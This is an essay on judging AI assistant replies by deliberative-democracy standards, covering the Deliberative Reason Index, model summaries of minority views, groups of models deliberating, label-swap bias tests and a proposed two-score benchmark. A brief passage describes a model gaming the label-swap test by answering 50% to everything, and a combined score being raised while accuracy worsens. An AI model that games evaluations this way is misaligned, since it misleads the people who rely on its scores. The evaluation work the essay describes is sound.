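James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if people had time to study an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material and bring them together. The participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who hold competing views, and then answer the survey again. In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin lists five conditions for judging the discussion:

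- Information: participants have reasonably accurate information that they consider relevant.
- Substantive balance: people with other views answer the arguments that one side offers.
- Diversity: the participants represent the main positions held by the public.
- Conscientiousness: participants sincerely weigh the arguments.
- Equal consideration: participants judge each argument on its merits, whoever offers it.

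Substantive balance is a better guide for an assistant than giving each side equal space. In a reply about facilitated communication, for example, an assistant following it would report the objection that formal testing made participants anxious, then explain why anxiety can't account for the results.

### Do shared reasons lead to shared conclusions?

A group can meet all of these conditions and still learn nothing from its discussion, so *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures a result of the discussion. Its Deliberative Reason Index is based on the idea that if members of a group understand an issue in the same way, any two of them should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on the reasons.

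Each member privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of options, both before and after the discussion. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and another for the options. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that their orders are exactly reversed. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index in this form:

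gap for a pair = |correlation on reasons − correlation on options|

index = 1 − 2 × average gap over all pairs

Suppose that an agronomist, a neighbour and the grower rank four statements by how strongly they agree with them:

| Statement | Agronomist | Neighbour | Grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the soil matters most | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Trials elsewhere are a fair guide to this valley | 2 | 2 | 3 |
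| Rye could delay sowing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| One bad harvest would be a disaster | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The agronomist prefers sowing the whole field to sowing half of it, and sowing half to sowing none. Before they talk, the neighbour and the grower both rank these options in the opposite order. The neighbour then notices that he shares nearly all of the agronomist's reasons and adopts the agronomist's ranking, although nobody changes their mind about the statements.

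| Pair | Reasons | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomist and neighbour | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Agronomist and grower | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Neighbour and grower | −0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.2 |

The average gap falls from 1.2 to 0.13, so the index rises from −1.4 to 0.73. Before and after the discussion, two of the three pairs disagree completely about what to do. The index rises because, after the discussion, the disagreement follows from what each person believes and cares about.

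Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows scores as low as −3, and the first score here is below −1. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) can calculate the index with either an original formula or an adjusted one, so anyone who publishes a score should say which formula produced it.

In real groups, scores usually start near zero or above. One Australian citizens' jury considered what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Its members agreed on many of the considerations from the start, but misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had split them over the options. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 during the discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues found an increase in 16 of 19 forums, all in Western countries. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control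 group that only filled in the surveys did not.

### Writing the survey automatically

The index depends on a good list of statements, and researchers usually build one from long interviews and a study of the media. If the list leaves out a consideration, two people may seem to disagree for no reason. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a master's thesis, hands much of this work to a language model. The method has four steps:

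1. Collect a large set of news articles on the issue.
2. Sort them into subtopics by how close their meaning is to sample statements.
3. Have a language model draft considerations and policy options from the most relevant articles.
4. Have people choose the final list.

Flechtner used the method for a Swiss citizens' assembly of 100 people on the cost of health care, and checked it against a survey that researchers had written by hand for an assembly on food policy. The method makes the index much less work to use. But it draws on newspapers, which rarely print the kind of thing a farmer knows, such as when his lower field will carry a tractor. A survey for the valley would need statements from the growers, including some that nobody has written down.

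### How well models summarise minority opinions

A model that summarises many people's views may also lose some of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this loss. The researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five language models then produced 750 summaries from samples of different sizes.

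Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, rated the summaries. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well a summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small language model to predict people's ratings and kept 900 to test it. The trained model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next best model. Even so, the trained model will often be wrong about what a particular person would think of a summary.

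The researchers used the judge to score 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall scores were close together, from 0.550 for the smallest to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Summaries improved as models received more opinions, but stopped improving at about 100.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and by using software to find opinions with unusual content. The table shows how much lower the summaries scored on representing minority opinions than on representing the rest.

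| How the researchers identified the minority | Tariffs | AI and people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's own answer | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software that finds unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The gaps are still modest. On the five-point scale people used, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.02 is about a sixth.

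The two methods found almost entirely different people, with an overlap below 10%. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, even when their views were common. People the software picked out made rare arguments, such as that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and often didn't think of themselves as unusual. Practitioners can be in either position. A farmer who can't explain his judgment may sound unsure of it, and the farmer with the split field has evidence of a kind his neighbours lack. A developer who checks for only one kind of minority could miss the other.

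### Models that deliberate with one another

Some developers have proposed using models to stand in for absent people. An assistant could, for example, simulate a debate between an agronomist and a grower before it replies. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner tests whether groups of models deliberate as people do.

Each group of five AI agents took the survey from a real citizens' assembly twice. Between the surveys, some groups discussed the assembly's topic over two rounds with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, some did so with a one-line instruction, and some had no discussion. The study covered 12 topics and 11 set-ups. Nine set-ups used a single model from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Kimi families, and two mixed the families. Each of the three conditions was run five times for every topic and set-up, making 1,980 runs.

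| Measure | Groups of models | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The first row covers both kinds of instruction and uses an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. The other model figures come from the groups with detailed instructions. The models were polite, gave reasons and acknowledged one another, so by this measure they discussed about as well as people. But they began with about a third of the human groups' diversity, and their views moved slightly further apart, while people's moved closer together. The models improved most on a practical question about a bridge, and their scores fell on health care reform and on begging.

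The evidence that the models lacked diversity is stronger than the evidence that they gained less than people on the index. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is −0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people, so the true difference could be small. Part of the lack of diversity comes from the design, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with random variation switched off. But mixing model families raised the starting distance only to about 9.5.

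Flechtner also gave agents personas based on real participants' survey answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index didn't improve. The agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on the options, whereas people's agreement had grown more on the options. The trial was small, with 60 discussions on three topics.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used models to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle with a correct answer. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion. In the comparison with 98 groups, the models reached full agreement more often than people did, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Their agreement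 was not related to whether the group was correct.

An assistant that stages a debate between an imaginary agronomist and an imaginary grower hasn't consulted a real agronomist or grower. The exercise may help it think of objections, but it still has to check them against what real growers have reported.

### Checks on a single reply

Most of these standards become usable if a developer applies them to the text of a reply and the sources behind it.

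| Standard | Check | The reply fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Those affected are included | People from each side read the account of their own case and rate it from 1 to 5 | Either side gives it a low rating |
| Positions come with reasons | A coder applies the justification codes to each side's case | It leaves out a reason that the source gave |
| Each side's arguments get an answer | A coder lists the main arguments and looks for a response to each | An argument that could change the decision has no answer |
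| The information is accurate | A checker compares each claim with its source | It invents or stretches a claim |
| The conclusion follows from the reasons | A reader sees the reasons without the estimate and guesses it | Most readers' guesses are far from the estimate |
| The speaker's status doesn't decide the matter | The developer swaps the speakers' titles | The estimate changes without good reason |

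The check on conclusions is based on the idea behind the Deliberative Reason Index, though the index itself requires a group of people. The checks leave out constructive politics because it would reward a model for inventing a compromise about facts. Sowing rye on half the field is a sensible compromise about what to do, but it doesn't change how likely rye is to work.

For the ratings in the first check, the developer should use the less satisfied side's average. If agronomists rate the account of their case at 4.8 and growers rate theirs at 2.2, the overall average of 3.5 obscures the growers' dissatisfaction. Tessler and colleagues describe a similar choice for AI mediators, which can weigh everyone's satisfaction equally or consider only the least satisfied participant. The raters should see the account without the verdict, because people who dislike the verdict may mark down a fair description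 of their case.

Even the longer reply to the grower, which put the chance at 65%, has a fault by these checks. The neighbours might say that it gave their results but left out their reason. They think there is only an even chance of clearing the rye in time, because the ground stays wet. The reply includes a question about when one neighbour cleared his crop but doesn't explain why that matters. The growers' case would probably score only a 1 on the justification codes. One more sentence would fix this: "They say wet ground often stops them clearing the rye in time, so the maize goes in late."

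If a practitioner has no reasons to give, a coder should check that the reply gives the practitioner's record of being right, and should not penalise the reply for a missing argument.

### Swapping the labels

A developer can test an assistant against Fishkin's condition of equal consideration by asking it the same question twice with the sources' job titles swapped. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new dressing reduces infections. In the first version of the question, a professor randomly assigned 400 patients to the new dressing or the old one, and found infections in 6% of those with the new dressing and 12% of those with the old. A nurse remembers several patients who did badly with the new dressing. In the second version, the developer swaps the words "professor" and "nurse" and changes nothing else.

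label effect = estimate when the professor has the comparison − estimate when the nurse has it

If the assistant puts the chance that the dressing works at 75% in the first version and 60% in the second, the label effect is 15 percentage points, and the assistant has given the nurse's comparison less weight than the same comparison by a professor. Because the assistant's answers vary from run to run, the developer should ask each version many times and check that the effect is larger than the ordinary variation. The evidence should also stay in the same order, because the assistant may favor whichever source comes first.

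The assistant should change its estimate when a job title adds relevant information. If the question says only that a professor recommends the dressing and a nurse doesn't, the assistant has little to go on besides their jobs. It may reasonably infer that the professor has read the trials, or that the nurse has changed hundreds of dressings. The inference also depends on the claim. If the two disagree about whether the dressing hurts when it comes off, the nurse has probably seen it removed far more often than the professor, and the patient knows best.

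Once the question describes what each source observed, how often and with what feedback, the source's title should have little further effect on the assistant's judgment. Some effect may still be justified, since a professor might be more likely to have run the comparison properly. The developer can remove most of this doubt about the comparison by stating in both versions of the question that the same independent team checked the records. If the title still has a large effect after that, it is hard to defend.

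A model could pass this test by answering 50% to everything, so the developer should also keep the titles and reverse the infection rates, as in the test for ritual dissent. A good model's estimate should fall sharply when the rates are reversed and barely move when only the titles change. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured institutions over individuals, so they would probably fail the label swap.

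### The objection from legitimacy

One could object that these standards don't address the grower's question. Deliberative theorists want to know when a decision is binding on people who disagree with it. In Habermas's account, a shared rule needs the acceptance of everyone it affects, and they reach that acceptance by arguing with one another. The grower's neighbours don't have to accept her decision about her own field. The agronomists and growers haven't argued with one another either, so a fair summary of both groups' views gives her decision no democratic authority.

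The objection also applies to tools that work with groups. Flechtner argues that participants' approval of the Habermas Machine's statements doesn't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the machine produced wording everybody could accept. An assistant's reply to one user is even further from deliberation, because the people it describes never see it.

Fair representation also doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is true. If five facilitators in 1991 shared the same reasons and the same false conclusion, every gap between them would be zero and their Deliberative Reason Index would be a perfect 1. Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index not to measure whether a group's conclusion is right. They argue that a group that considers everything relevant can weed out conspiracy theories, because its members hold one another to account for factual claims. That works only if someone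 in the group has the missing fact, and none of the five facilitators has run a test with different pictures.

The standards can also help an assistant avoid mistakes, which is the best reply to the first half of the objection. Scientists in Cumbria ruined an experiment because they ignored what the farmers told them about fences. If someone had checked whether the farmers would recognise their own case in the scientists' plan, their warning would have come up whether or not they had a right to be heard.

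The standards matter for their own sake when the decision is shared. Suppose the valley's council asks the same assistant whether to use public money to pay every farmer to sow rye. Some farmers would lose maize, and they have a claim to be heard whether or not their forecasts are accurate.

Flechtner goes further, concluding that on questions of value current models should support human discussion rather than take part as reasoners themselves. They could summarise information, translate, help with organisation, prompt people to consider points they have missed, and help moderators spot breaches of the rules. People would still decide what counts as a good reason. Tessler and colleagues see a larger role for AI as a mediator, but they too want people to be able to check that it treats them fairly.

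Flechtner's advice is sound for the council. The assistant could prepare a page that summarizes what the trials found and what the growers have seen, and lists where the two groups contradict each other. The agronomists and growers could then meet and question one another, and might discover that they had been talking about different fields. But the advice goes too far if it stops the assistant from giving the grower an estimate. Flechtner's evidence concerns questions with no checkable answer, but the grower can weigh her harvest. The grower also has to buy seed by autumn, and a meeting may not happen by then.

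### A test with separate scores

A test of this whole task should measure accuracy and fair representation on the same replies. If it used different replies for each, a model could learn to be blunt in one part and diplomatic in the other. The test could work like this:

1. Choose disputes between experts and practitioners that ended after the model's training data did, and give the model only the evidence available beforehand.
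2. Ask for a reply to a particular user, with a probability for a stated claim.
3. Score the probability against the outcome.
4. Remove the verdict and have people from each side rate the account of their own case.
5. Run the label swap and the change of evidence on a sample of the disputes.

For accuracy, the developer can convert the Brier score so that a model that always says 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. For representation, the rating from the less satisfied side can run from 0 to 1 as well:

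accuracy = 1 − average Brier score ÷ 0.25

representation = (less satisfied side's average rating − 1) ÷ 4

Suppose that two models take the test:

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Lower rating | Representation | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The two models have the same total score, but they would give very different answers to a parent who asked about facilitated communication in 1994. Model A might put the chance that the child is writing the messages at 3%, and wrongly describe the facilitators as frauds. Model B might carefully explain why facilitators believe in the method, and put the chance at 45%. A parent who trusted Model B could act on a false accusation. Model A's reply would protect the family, even though it is unfair to the facilitators.

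The order could be reversed for the valley's council. If everyone accepts the yield figures and the argument is about how much maize to give up for the soil, Model A's better forecasts add little, and its poor account of the farmers' concerns could lead the council to overlook them.

A developer could also raise a single total by improving one score while making another worse. For example, rewriting Model A's style could raise representation from 0.20 to 0.50 but lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60. The average would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, even though the model had become worse at telling a parent who was typing. The developer should instead set a minimum for each score before the test and publish both scores, along with the label effect in percentage points.

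Both scores are hard to obtain. Measuring accuracy requires recently settled disputes, which are scarce. SciConBench partly avoids this scarcity by using the conclusions of medical reviews, but it doesn't test whether patients would recognise their own case. Measuring representation requires real growers, nurses and patients as raters, because a model trained to imitate them may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. The raters should include people with minority views within each side, because eleven of the twelve growers might be content with a reply that never mentioned the split field.
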